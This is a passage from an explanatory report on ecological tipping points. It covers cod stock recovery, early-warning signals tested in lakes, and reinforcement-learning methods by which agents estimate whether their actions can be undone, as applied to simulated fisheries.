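With M = 0.4 and no fishing, a stock above 0.10 grows to 2.40, and a smaller one dies out. With M = 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.25, and a stock above it grows only to 1.00. A stock of 0.2 would therefore recover at M = 0.4 but die out at M = 0.8. A food shortage that raises M can turn a slow recovery into a permanent loss.

The evidence for depensation is mixed. Myers and colleagues (1995) tested 128 fish stocks and found significant depensation in only three. The department found no clear sign of it in northern cod but notes that other research found it in 3Ps. Regular suspects that northern cod never became scarce enough for the effect to appear, in which case the data cannot show its threshold.

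Managers can act on only some of these mechanisms. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advisory Report 2023/035* (2023) concludes that the model's estimate of natural mortality for northern Gulf cod probably includes some unrecorded catch. Better enforcement could reduce deaths from unrecorded fishing, but not from starvation.

### Pooled records of collapsed stocks

In *Collapse and recovery of marine fishes*, Hutchings (2000) examined 90 stocks. Many stocks of cod, haddock and other species had recovered little or not at all up to 15 years after losing 45 to 99 per cent of their spawning stock. Herring and their relatives, which mature early, were a possible exception. A follow-up, *Influence of population decline, fishing, and spawner variability*, reports the same pattern after declines of more than 60 per cent, even where managers had cut fishing considerably. Among stocks where fishing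 had fallen, recovery varied predictably with the speed of the earlier decline.

In 2013 another team published a more hopeful analysis of 153 stocks that had fallen below half of B_MSY, some of them more than once, for a total of 184 cases. The team estimated how long each case took to return to B_MSY, accounting for stocks that had not yet recovered. Leaving those out would have made recovery look faster than it is.

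For a stock at 40 per cent of B_MSY, the median recovery time was five years with no fishing. A quarter of such stocks would recover in under three years, and another quarter would take more than ten. If fishing continued at the rate that produces the largest sustainable catch, the median rose only to eight years, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 5 to 27 years. Recovery was slower and less predictable for stocks below 20 per cent of B_MSY, a common definition of collapse. For some collapsed cod stocks, the median was about ten years, but this estimate was very uncertain.

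Very intense overfishing over a long period delayed recovery. But stocks depleted by moderate overfishing over more than 50 years recovered faster than stocks depleted by similar overfishing in under 30 years. The team suggested that the slowly depleted stocks had adapted by maturing earlier, or that bad environmental conditions had helped to deplete the others. If the second explanation is right, a sudden collapse under moderate fishing is a warning that bad conditions may persist after fishing stops.

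Sguotti and colleagues (2019) asked whether cod recover along the path by which they declined. They fitted a model to 19 Atlantic cod stocks in which the resting points of the stock x satisfy

α + βx − x³ = 0

In the model, fishing changes α and sea temperature changes β. When β is zero or less, each level of fishing has one stable state. When β is positive, the stock has two stable states for any α between −2(β/3)^1.5 and 2(β/3)^1.5. Doubling β makes that range 2.8 times as wide. They found that warming could produce this hysteresis in most of the stocks.

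The result makes hysteresis in cod plausible but does not establish it. Most of the records contain one large decline and little recovery, and the sea warmed during the same decades. As with the lakes, a stock that responds slowly to reduced fishing will trace a loop even without hysteresis.

The three analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Hutchings compared stocks with their size before the decline, while the 2013 team used B_MSY, which is a lower target. With no extra deaths, a stock in the model above that starts at a tenth of its unfished size takes 5 years to reach half of that size and 10 years to reach 90 per cent. Baum, Davis and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *Collapse and recovery of marine fishes*, note that a species that has declined enough to be listed as endangered is often still near the level that fisheries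 managers aim for.

The stocks also differ in how far they had fallen. Many in Hutchings's sample had fallen very far, whereas a stock could qualify for the 2013 analysis at 49 per cent of B_MSY. The most hopeful figures in that analysis depend on managers cutting fishing quickly and avoiding a collapse, which few did. Of the 62 stocks still depleted, only 23 per cent were being fished below the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch.

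### What a forecaster could have estimated in 1990

A forecaster in 1990 did not have these pooled records, and many of the collapses in them had not yet happened. But the later results show roughly the best estimate that complete data on other stocks could support. For a collapsed cod stock with almost no fishing, that estimate would have been a median recovery time of about ten years, with a substantial chance of several decades. The government's figure of two years was shorter than the fastest quarter of recoveries among stocks that had not collapsed.

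The forecaster would also have needed to know how far the northern cod stock had fallen, and official estimates of its size were too high. A sound forecast would have combined the uncertainty about the stock's current size with the uncertainty about its recovery. The range of likely recovery times would have been even wider, but the government would have had reason to plan for a closure much longer than two years.

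The size of the collapse would probably not have shown which stock would recover. Even in 1997, a ranking based on progress so far would have put the south coast stock first, since it had risen above its limit, and northern cod well behind, since it was close to its lowest level on record. By 2026 their order had reversed. The difference depended on how heavily people fished after reopening, on capelin and on the temperature of two neighbouring stretches of sea.

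### A verdict of "irreversible" in 2010

By 2010, 18 years of evidence suggested that the collapse of northern cod was irreversible, but the stock's main period of growth was just beginning. Under the limit adopted in 2023, the stock left the critical zone in 2016, though it still has not recovered under the limit used in 2010. The south coast stock has not yet recovered under either limit, so its collapse could still prove irreversible.

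A conclusion that northern cod would never return would have been partly right about how little more managers could do. They had already cut fishing to a low level, and the later growth seems to have depended largely on more food and better ocean conditions. But that conclusion could also have led them to stop limiting fishing, the one thing they controlled. If the government had then let boats fish the remaining cod as heavily as they fished the south coast after 1997, the cod might never have returned.

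A more useful statement in 2010 would have been that northern cod had not recovered after 18 years, that fishing was killing less than 5 per cent of the older fish each year, and that capelin were still scarce. Managers would have known from it to keep catches low and watch the capelin, and they could have updated it every year without having to reverse it.

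## Check for warning signs before a threshold

Records of other lakes and fisheries give an agent a starting estimate, but they cannot show how close a particular lake is to a tipping point. Ecologists look for evidence of this in early-warning signals, which are statistical changes they expect in a system's measurements before some tipping points. The main signals are slower recovery from small shocks, larger fluctuations and consecutive measurements that are more alike.

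### Why recovery slows

Suppose a wet spring raises phosphorus in the clear model lake by a small amount x above its resting level. The lake then loses an extra bx per year, but the mud also releases a little more. The excess shrinks at a rate of λx, where

λ = b − 8P^7/(1 + P^8)^2

Excess phosphorus takes 1/λ years to fall to 37 per cent of its original size. In very clear water, recycling barely responds to the extra phosphorus, so λ is close to the loss rate, b. At the tipping point, the extra recycling cancels the extra loss, so λ is zero and the excess stays. Ecologists call the slowing of recovery near the tipping point critical slowing down.

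If the lake also receives a random shock each year, then

next year's x = a × this year's x + shock, with a = e^(−λ)

The correlation between one year's reading and the next, called the autocorrelation, is a. If the shocks have variance s², the variance V of x has to satisfy V = a²V + s², which gives

V = s²/(1 − a²)

As λ falls towards zero, a rises towards 1 and V grows without limit. The table uses the lake with b = 0.8, which collapses at a load of 0.510. The shocks have a standard deviation of 0.01.

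| Load | λ | Years to recover from a small shock (1/λ) | Autocorrelation | Standard deviation of phosphorus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.3 | 0.45 | 0.011 |
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 0.011 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 3.2 | 0.73 | 0.015 |
| 0.508 | 0.13 | 7.5 | 0.88 | 0.021 |

Most of the change comes very late. At a load of 0.40, nearly four fifths of the way to collapse, the lake looks almost the same as at 0.30. At 0.508, the threshold is only about two standard deviations above the resting level, so a random fluctuation would probably tip the lake before λ reached zero. A lake with a gentler recycling curve would show warning signs earlier.

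The signal is also hard to measure. The standard error of an autocorrelation a estimated from n readings is roughly √((1 − a²)/n). To tell an autocorrelation of 0.45 from one of 0.73 with reasonable confidence, a manager would need about 65 readings at each load, which would take 65 years at one reading a year. Algae respond within days, so daily readings of algae could supply 65 in one summer.

Other causes can produce the same statistics. Stormier weather increases the variance, and longer wet and dry spells increase the autocorrelation, even if the lake is no closer to tipping. Comparing the lake with a nearby one that has the same weather helps to rule these out.

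### Adding predatory fish to Peter Lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, looked for warning signs in a whole lake. Peter Lake in Michigan was full of small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. The team added 42 largemouth bass, which eat small fish, in three batches in 2008 and 2009. The bass bred, and by late summer 2009 the lake held nearly 1,300 young ones. The team left neighbouring Paul Lake, where bass already dominated, unchanged for comparison. By about August 2010, small fish were as scarce in Peter Lake as in Paul Lake.

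The team measured chlorophyll in both lakes by hand every day and with floating sensors every five minutes. They calculated most of the indicators over a window of the previous 28 days. Windows shorter than about 20 days gave noisy results.

In July 2009 the recovery rate in Peter Lake fell close to zero and autocorrelation approached 1. Variance was high for most of that summer. The signals returned in 2010 and faded as the new food web settled. Paul Lake showed no sign of a weather shock. In the three years before the experiment, its chlorophyll had varied more, relative to its average, than Peter Lake's.

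The signals came more than a year before the food web finished changing, but after the change had begun. Carpenter and colleagues note that they did not design the experiment to test whether the change could still be reversed.

### Stopping a bloom

Pace and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, published in 2017 as *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings*. They decided which indicator levels would make them stop, then gradually added nutrients to Peter Lake. They added nutrients to Tuesday Lake throughout the experiment and none to Paul Lake.

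When the indicators crossed the limits, the team stopped adding nutrients to Peter Lake. According to the University of Virginia, the signals came more than two weeks before the bloom. Algal growth in Peter Lake soon declined to a level similar to that in the lake without added nutrients, while a large bloom formed in the lake that was still receiving them.

This experiment is the best evidence that managers can act on a signal in time, but it comes from one lake, where the team could turn off the only source of extra nutrients in a day. Contamin and Ellison (2009) ask whether a system has too much inertia for managers to stop a shift once they detect it. Farm runoff is far harder to stop quickly than an experimenter's nutrient supply. Tuesday Lake is also an imperfect comparison because its water is darker.

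The two lakes had responded differently to an earlier enrichment, which Carpenter, Batt and colleagues (2015) report in *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms*. They counted a signal when an indicator rose more than two standard deviations above its level in Paul Lake. In Peter Lake, both variance and autocorrelation rose more than 55 days before a bloom. Tuesday Lake had no bloom, but its autocorrelation rose after about 14 days. The team still counted Tuesday Lake as a correct all-clear because its standard deviation did not rise until day 80. A manager who relied on autocorrelation alone would have had a false alarm.

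Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, found warning signals in all but one instance across six enrichments, and more signals before larger blooms. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* (2022) pooled experiments with and without added nutrients. An alarm based on standard deviation was 2.5 to 8.3 times as likely when a lake was heading for a bloom as when it was not. An alarm based on autocorrelation did no better than chance. Maps of the lake surface gave little or no warning, although *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (2017) had reported spatial signals before another induced bloom.

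In *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss*, Pace (2017) stresses that managers also need models, reference lakes and prior knowledge of the lake. Few managers have all three, and even fewer have a sensor that takes readings every five minutes.

### Ordinary monitoring records

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* tested the signals on monthly and yearly plankton averages from nine lakes. The team first classified each record by whether plankton had jumped between two states in a way that suggested a tipping point. This left 44 records that led up to such a jump and 242 that did not. They then prepared the data in the way that gave the signals the best chance of detecting the jumps.

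Even so, most indicators did no better than chance. The best group, which combined several species and used all the data up to each date, was right 59 per cent of the time with monthly data and 71 per cent with yearly data (uncertainty range 47 to 87 per cent). The true success rates may differ somewhat, because the team had to infer which lakes had tipped from the same short records.

Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, compared warning signals with sharp turns in abundance in 126 records of 55 kinds of marine and freshwater organisms. Signals and turns coincided in only 9 per cent of cases for variance and 13 per cent for autocorrelation. About half of the cases were false alarms, and the rest were turns without a signal. Many of those turns were probably not tipping points, so the study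 tests whether the signals work as a general alarm, not whether the theory behind them is correct.

Gsell (2016) tested four indicators on five freshwater systems with known transitions. The magazine Resource (2017) reported that the signals appeared in some cases but were ambiguous, partly because researchers had sampled only every week or two. Scheffer told the magazine that he now prefers the term "indicators of resilience", because chance always affects when a system shifts. That term fits the derivation above, in which the statistics measure λ and not the date of a collapse.

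Warning signs have worked better for the narrower task of predicting algal blooms. In *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms*, Tassone, Foster and colleagues (2026) used monitoring data from eight US lakes. Signals in how fast each lake's organisms produced and consumed organic matter preceded 86 per cent of blooms. Water temperature and chlorophyll worked even better. But these warnings come days or weeks before a bloom, and a bloom can pass without lasting change.

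### What an alarm means when collapses are rare

The survey of 24,452 US lakes found the potential for a regime shift in 13 per cent of the lakes whose algae respond to climate, or about 4 per cent of all the lakes. If half of the lakes with that potential are now approaching a threshold, that would be about 20 in every 1,000 lakes.

EWSNet, a machine-learning detector in the nine-lake test, raised an alarm for 92 per cent of the monthly records that led up to a jump, but also for 80 per cent of those that did not. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 lakes were approaching a threshold, it would raise about 18 true alarms and 784 false ones. A lake with an alarm would have a 2.3 per cent chance of approaching a threshold, compared with 2 per cent before the alarm.

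An alarm multiplies the odds by the true-alarm rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The table applies this rule to EWSNet and to both ends of the range for standard deviation in the enrichment experiments.

| Ratio of true-alarm rate to false-alarm rate | Chance after an alarm, starting from 2 per cent | Starting from 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 (EWSNet, monthly data) | 2.3 per cent | 22 per cent |
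| 2.5 (standard deviation, low end) | 4.9 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 8.3 (standard deviation, high end) | 14 per cent | 67 per cent |

Even the best detector in the table would be right only about one time in seven if used on every lake, but about two times in three if used on lakes that managers already had reason to worry about, for instance because the phosphorus load was rising.

Checking more indicators makes false alarms more common. The sensors in the enrichment experiments recorded five variables, and the team calculated two main indicators for each. If the ten indicators were independent and each had a 2.3 per cent probability of crossing a two-standard-deviation limit by chance, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 21 per cent at each check.

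Another problem is that researchers often test the signals on historical records chosen because the system collapsed. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations under constant conditions, with no approaching tipping point, and picked out those that had collapsed by chance. Many of these showed the usual signals, because a chance collapse tends to follow a run of bad years, which looks like slowing recovery. A signal in a record chosen this way is therefore poor evidence that conditions were getting worse, or that a manager could have seen the collapse coming.

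In a companion paper the same year, they compared detectors' rates of true and false alarms at different alarm limits. With a lower limit, a detector catches more collapses but raises more false alarms, and with records of realistic length there may be no limit that makes both rates acceptable. Managers should therefore ask for both rates before relying on a detector.

### Machine-learning detectors

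Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, trained a neural network on many simulated records, some from systems approaching one of several kinds of tipping point and some from systems that were not. The network learned to estimate the probability of each kind. It generally outperformed variance and autocorrelation on simulated systems and on records that included ancient climate shifts.

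EWSNet, which works in a similar way, did much worse on the nine lakes, and its results depended on how the team scaled the data. With scaling, it raised few false alarms but detected only 12 per cent of the jumps in monthly data. Its developers recommend tuning it to the system being studied. The team deliberately did not, so a tuned version might have done better. If the council in the two-period example used the untuned version as its survey, waiting would be worth about 1, the same as waiting and learning nothing.

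Some newer networks are designed for a harder task, estimating the driver level at which a system will tip. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2025) reports accurate results on simulations and some real records. But *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, published in June 2026, still calls it a critical challenge to test forecasts before the outcome is known. A network that recognises past collapses could have the weakness that Boettiger and Hastings described.

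### Changes without warning

A single large shock can tip a system that recovers quickly from small ones. A flood can push the model lake over its threshold at a load of 0.3, where λ is still 0.79. A heatwave can do the same to a reef.

A driver can also change faster than anyone can measure the response. If a new outfall raises the lake's load from 0.30 to 0.55 in one step, the load skips the range where the warning signs would have appeared.

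For some systems the speed of the change is itself the danger, which scientists call rate-induced tipping. Suppose corals can adapt to warmer water, and let z be how far their heat tolerance lags behind the temperature. If the water warms at speed v, then in invented units

dz/dt = v − z(1 − z)

The last term is the speed of adaptation, which peaks at 0.25 when the lag z is 0.5. Once z passes 1, too few corals survive to adapt, and the lag grows even if warming stops. At v = 0.2, the lag settles at 0.28, however warm the water gets. At v = 0.3, the corals cannot keep up, and the lag passes 1 after about ten years, when the water has warmed by 3.1 units. At v = 0.2, the same warming would have taken 15 years, and the reef would have survived.

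No temperature is a tipping point in this model, so an agent could keep the water below a fixed limit and still lose the reef. If warming suddenly accelerated from zero to 0.3, the corals would have been recovering normally from small shocks until then. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, trained a network to detect this kind of tipping in simulated systems, so there may be other warning signs even when the standard one is absent.

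Warning signals can even move in the opposite direction. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes work by Titus and Watson in which a gradual change narrows the range of states from which a system recovers. Recovery gets faster as the transition approaches, while variance and autocorrelation fall. An agent watching for a rise in variance or autocorrelation would wrongly conclude that the risk was falling.

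### Brief overshoots

Crossing a tipping point does not always cause a collapse, because the system takes time to respond. Suppose the load on the model lake jumps from 0.30 to above the tipping point of 0.510, then later drops suddenly to a lower level. The lake recovers if phosphorus has not by then passed the threshold for the final load, which is 1.00 at a load of 0.30 and 0.79 at a load of 0.50.

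| Load during the overshoot | Longest safe overshoot, returning to 0.30 | Returning to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 16 years | 13 years |
| 0.55 | 7.2 years | 5.3 years |
| 0.60 | 4.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.80 | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |

When a system is only slightly past its tipping point, quadrupling the overshoot roughly halves the time it can safely stay there. Ritchie and colleagues (2021) derived a similar trade-off for the climate in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*. Slow systems such as ice sheets can safely overshoot for much longer than fast ones.

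The times in the table are upper limits because they leave out chance shocks and assume that the manager can cut the load immediately. They also assume that r stays at 1, although phosphorus would be building up in the mud throughout the overshoot. A manager with yearly readings could not estimate autocorrelation in seven years, so measuring the load and the rising phosphorus directly would give better evidence of an overshoot.

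### Near a tipping point is not the same as irreversible

A warning signal may show that a change is near without showing whether it can be undone. All three model lakes reach an autocorrelation of 0.9 shortly before they collapse, even though the lake with b = 2 is reversible, the one with b = 0.8 is hysteretic and the one with b = 0.4 is irreversible. Kéfi and colleagues showed that the signals can also come before gradual, fully reversible changes.

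A detector that correctly identified the kind of tipping point would not solve this, because all three lakes tip through a fold, where the stable state meets the threshold and disappears. The recovery load depends on the turbid state, which readings taken while the lake is clear don't measure.

A change in an unmeasured slow variable can make a lake's collapse irreversible without producing a detectable warning sign. In the clear lake with b = 0.8, a rise in r from 1 to 1.2 has this effect, but at a load of 0.3 it raises the lake's autocorrelation only from 0.453 to 0.454, a difference no monitoring programme could detect.

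Peter Lake's quick recovery is also little evidence of how lakes with a long history of pollution recover. In the earlier enrichment, Peter Lake received about 0.2 grams of phosphorus per square metre in the 70 days before the bloom. Lake Veluwe received more than 3 grams per square metre every year before its clean-up, and phosphorus had much longer to build up in its mud.

An agent that used alarms to estimate irreversibility would protect the lake with b = 2 as carefully as the one with b = 0.4. It would also get no alarm while phosphorus in the mud made recovery impossible.

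## Let an agent learn which actions it can undo

An agent could try to learn from experience whether it can reverse a collapse, by acting and recording which actions it manages to undo. It can't get this information from warning signals. Reinforcement learning researchers have built estimators of this kind since at least 2017, often to spare people from resetting stuck robots. Unlike relative reachability, these estimators don't need to compare every state with every other. The researchers tested them on puzzles, gridworlds and simulated robots.

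### Practise the way back

A robot that learns by repeated attempts normally needs a person to put everything back after each one. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together. One attempts the task, and the other, the reset policy, tries to return to the starting state. The reset policy has a value Q_reset(s, a), which estimates how well the reset will go if the robot takes action a in state s. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is the probability of success. The robot takes an action only if

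Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

Otherwise the reset policy takes over. A person has to step in only after the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row. In effect, the robot learns its own capture basin by practising.

In a gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78 per cent and hardly slowed learning. A simulated arm that pushed a puck eventually earned as much reward as one trained in the usual way and needed half as many manual resets. Because one neural network's estimate can be badly wrong for a state that was not in its training data, the team trained 20 networks and, in the most cautious version, blocked an action if any of them gave it a low value. With this version, the gridworld agent stopped exploring and failed the task when Q_min was too high.

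### Infer it from the order of events

Vases are whole before they are broken, and hardly ever the other way round. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, used this regularity to give each state a number h that tends to rise over time. One version of their method chooses h to maximise

E[h(s_{t+1}) − h(s_t)] − λE[(h(s_{t+1}) − h(s_t))²]

The first term favours increases in h, and the second keeps them small. Suppose an agent moves only between two states, and a fraction p of the moves go from the first to the second. The best difference in h between them is (2p − 1)/(2λ), which is zero if the moves are equally common in both directions and largest if they all go one way. Any rise in h reduces the agent's reward by β times that rise.

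In a simulated room of 49 squares, h stayed level as the agent walked around and jumped by roughly the same amount each time the agent broke a vase. h therefore tracked the number of broken vases, which cannot be determined just by checking whether the agent can return to an earlier state.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a network on a simpler question: which of two observations from the same run came first? Let ψ(s, s′) be the probability that s′ came after s. The estimated reversibility of action a in state s is

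φ̄(s, a) = E[ψ(s′, s)]

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. The estimate is about 0.5 if the agent moves freely between the two states and near 0 if it never gets back. The agent can either pay a penalty for actions with low estimates or reject them and choose again.

An agent trained with the penalty consistently solved all 1,000 test levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. Another agent, using the rejection rule, learned to cross a garden without once stepping on the grass. But the team had first trained the estimator on records of an agent that moved at random, and that agent must have spoiled some grass.

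Grinsztajn and colleagues also proved that if an agent always picks each available action with a probability above ρ, any action it could undo within K steps has an estimate of at least ρ^K/2. A lower estimate proves that the action cannot be undone that quickly. This bound is useful for short returns but not for lakes. If a manager chooses at random each year whether to cut, hold or raise the load, the bound is about 0.06 for a two-year return and 3 × 10^−18 for a 36-year return. No lake record is long enough to establish an estimate that low.

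The order of events in a record also depends on who was acting. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a person who practises kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. Records of that person's work would show broken pots turning into whole ones. Similarly, if the phosphorus load only rose while a lake was being recorded, clear water always comes before turbid water, even in the reversible lake with b = 2. An agent trained on lakes during a clean-up would see the opposite order and might conclude that turbid water is the easier state to leave.

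Rahaman and colleagues found another weakness when they added a steadily advancing clock to the observations. Part of the rise in h then came from the clock. Gradual warming could raise h in the same way in a lake record, so the agent would receive a penalty every year whatever it did.

### Ask someone who knows

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, had a supervisor label states as reversible or irreversible. Once an agent is in an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, until someone resets it. Each run therefore has at most one boundary, which a binary search can find:

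1. Ask about the state in the middle of the run.
2. If it is reversible, search the later half. If not, search the earlier half.
3. Repeat until only one possible boundary is left.

Labelling a run of 40 states takes about six answers instead of 40. In a simulated maze, 3,260 answers were enough to label 200,000 states. The agent trained a classifier on the labels and used it to decide which states to avoid and when to call for help. It called for help 80 times in one simulated robot task and 124 times in another, or about once every 25,000 steps.

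For a lake, the supervisor would have to know whether anyone could still have restored it in, say, 1965, which is what the agent is trying to find out. The binary search also fails if a state counts as reversible only when it can recover within a set time. Suppose a turbid lake will clear after 36 years and the limit is 10 years. The lake is then labeled irreversible in year 5 but reversible in year 30, and the search assumes that labels never change back in this way.

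### Count the returns

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, used a simple counter. After taking action a in state s, the agent waits up to K steps. It records y = 1 if it gets back to s in that time and y = 0 otherwise, then updates its estimate:

Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Φ(s, a) + αy

The learning rate α sets how much each result counts. The agent then subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from its reward, so the penalty is larger for actions it has rarely undone.

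In a gridworld with a cliff, the full system reduced falls from 2.2 to 0.004 per episode. But almost all of the improvement came from rollback, a second component that returned the agent to its previous state after a bad step. With the counter alone, the agent fell 2.4 times per episode, slightly more often than an agent trained in the ordinary way. Rollback is easy in a simulator, but a lake manager has no equivalent.

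The best value of K was 2 in the cliff world and 0 in a simulated taxi task. The window must be far longer for a lake. Suppose an agent checks the hysteretic lake (b = 0.8) once a year and counts a return when phosphorus falls back below 0.5.

| Action | Return | Label for K = 10 | Label for K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the load from 0.30 to 0.50 for three years, then restore it | year 4 | 1 | 1 |
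| Raise the load from 0.30 to 0.55 for three years, then restore it | year 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Spill enough to raise P to 1.87, then hold the load at 0.14 | year 36 | 0 | 1 |
| Spill enough to raise P to 1.87, then hold the load at 0.15 | never | 0 | 0 |

With a 10-year window, the agent gives the same label to a lake that clears in 36 years and one that never clears. A 40-year window gives them different labels, but the agent has to wait 40 years for the last label.

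The first two rows can lead to a more dangerous mistake. In the first, the load stays just below the tipping point of 0.510, the lake recovers, and the agent records that it can undo an increase. If the agent then relies on this label to raise the load to 0.55 and leave it there, after about seven years cutting the load to 0.30 will no longer restore the lake. The three-year trial at 0.55 would not reveal this danger, because the lake recovers from that too. Both labels are correct for a three-year increase but wrong for a permanent one.

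The counter's estimate also changes slowly. Sorstkins and colleagues set α to 0.01, so an agent starting from Φ = 0.5 would have to fail to return 161 times before its estimate fell below 0.1.

### What happens when nobody measures the mud

A larger α speeds up learning, but it does not help if the agent cannot observe the slow variable. Suppose each spill adds as much phosphorus to the mud as a year of heavy discharge did in the earlier example. At the same minimum load, the lake takes 11, 13, 16, 22 and 77 years to clear after the first five spills, and it never clears after the sixth.

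With K = 100 and α = 0.2, the agent's estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.84 over the first five spills. The agent is therefore most confident just before the spill it cannot undo. After 100 years without a recovery, the estimate falls only to 0.67.

The lake's return times were getting longer, which was a warning, but the counter recorded an 11-year return and a 77-year return both as 1. An agent that stored the return times would have had some evidence that the lake was changing. If it also measured phosphorus in the mud, it could treat the first spill and the sixth as actions taken in different states, but it would still have no example of a permanent loss until it caused one.

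### One lake, one trial

All of these methods need examples of irreversible actions, which the agent gets by taking such actions itself or from the records of someone who did. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. A simulated robot can fall off a cliff thousands of times, but a lake that becomes permanently turbid provides only one example and can't be used for further trials.

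Successful trials are also weak evidence that a loss is unlikely. An agent would need 299 independent trials without a loss to be 95 per cent confident that an action has less than a 1 per cent chance of causing permanent loss. If each trial took ten years, that would take almost 3,000 years on one lake.

Small trials limit the damage. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (2023) points out that environmental managers, like these agents, already improve their decisions gradually through experience. But an agent that tries only actions it can undo will collect only labels of 1. The experiments on Moorea avoided this by risking many small patches of reef, some of which stayed overgrown. Their results may not hold for a whole lagoon.

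Records from similar systems include permanent or very long losses, and using them puts nothing new at risk. In *MOOR*, Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues apply offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing data, to fishery management. What such an agent learns depends on what past managers happened to try, and it may not hold even for a neighbouring system, as the Newfoundland cod stocks show.

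A simulator can provide as many collapses as the agent needs. It is the only one of the three that can provide as much experience as the robot studies used, and most fisheries work has relied on simulators.

### Agents trained on simulated fisheries

Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained an agent on a simulated ecosystem with hysteresis. The ecosystem collapses when an environmental pressure rises above about 0.215 and recovers only when the pressure falls to 0.165. The pressure starts at 0.19 and rises steadily unless the manager pays to reduce it. At 0.19 the ecosystem can be either healthy or collapsed, so a chance collapse there would not reverse itself. The cost of an action grows with the square of its size, so a rapid response is expensive.

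The team compared the agent with a rule that exactly cancelled each year's deterioration. Under the rule, the ecosystem stayed close to the tipping point, and in most of the 100 runs it eventually crossed that point by chance. The agent spent more at first to move the ecosystem away from the tipping point, but by about the 200th step it was ahead of the rule. After a collapse, the agent usually paid for the recovery, but in three runs it gave up, although more spending might have restored those ecosystems.

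The rule was a weak baseline because it was not designed to improve on the starting conditions. Standard harvest rules are a better comparison. Under constant escapement, boats catch everything above a set stock level and nothing below it. Under constant mortality, they catch the same share of the stock every year. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) tuned both rules and compared them with a trained agent over 100 simulated runs of up to 200 years.

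| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species with a tipping point | Agent matched constant escapement; constant mortality did much worse |
| Three species, one fished | All three did about equally well |
| Three species, two fished | Agent did best, then constant mortality |
| The same, with one species' growth rate halving over 100 years | Agent did best, then constant mortality |

In the last two fisheries, the agent did better because it adjusted the catch of one species based on the numbers of the others, which prevented most collapses. The escapement rule is best in many single-species models, but it ignored the interactions between species and often let one collapse.

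These results are good evidence that an agent can learn to avoid a collapse, but they provide little evidence about recovery. A run ended as soon as any species fell to 0.05, about a tenth or less of its natural level, so the agent never had to rebuild a collapsed population. The penalty for a collapse in year t was 100/t, which is 10 in year 10 but only 0.67 in year 150. The agent also saw the exact size of every stock, which the managers of northern cod did not.

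In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (2024; published in a journal in 2025), Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues studied fish populations with many size classes, partly to learn whether managers should measure the average weight of the fish as well as the stock. According to *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule*, a briefing on the project by the Quantitative Fisheries Center, measuring weight helped when the aim was to catch trophy fish, but not when it was to maximise the catch or avoid risk. Managers can thus use simulators to learn which measurements are worth paying for, provided that the simulators include the variables being measured.

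Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also applied an agent to real data. They trained it on a simple simulated fishery and gave it the estimated stock of Argentine hake for each year from 1986 to 2014. It recommended much smaller catches than the fleet took and would eventually have closed the fishery. They note that nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

### When the simulator is wrong

Researchers call these agents "model-free" because the learning algorithm does not use the equations of the fishery. The agent still learns from a simulator built on those equations, so it inherits their errors.

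The single-species fishery in *Pretty Darn Good Control* shows how much a small error can matter. Leaving out chance variation, the stock X follows

next year's X = X + X(1 − X) − βX²/(0.01 + X²) − catch

where β is the most that predators can eat in a year. The simulator uses β = 0.25. Suppose the true value is 3 per cent higher.

| | Simulator | Real fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Value of β | 0.25 | 0.2575 |
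| Largest steady catch per year | 0.0100 | 0.0028 |
| Stock below which it collapses even without fishing | 0.37 | 0.42 |

If boats take 2 per cent of the stock every year, the stock in the simulator settles at about 0.49, but the stock in the real fishery slowly declines. After about ten years the real stock falls below 0.42, and closing the fishery can no longer save it. An agent that relied on the simulator would still class the decline as reversible for nearly five more years, until the stock reached 0.37.

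Constant escapement works better under this error. If boats always leave 0.48 in the water, the real stock stays at that level and the catch is 72 per cent smaller than predicted. The manager would also learn from the poor catch, while the stock was still healthy, that the simulator was wrong. But this depends on accurate surveys. If they overstate the stock by 20 per cent, the boats leave only 0.40, which is too little.

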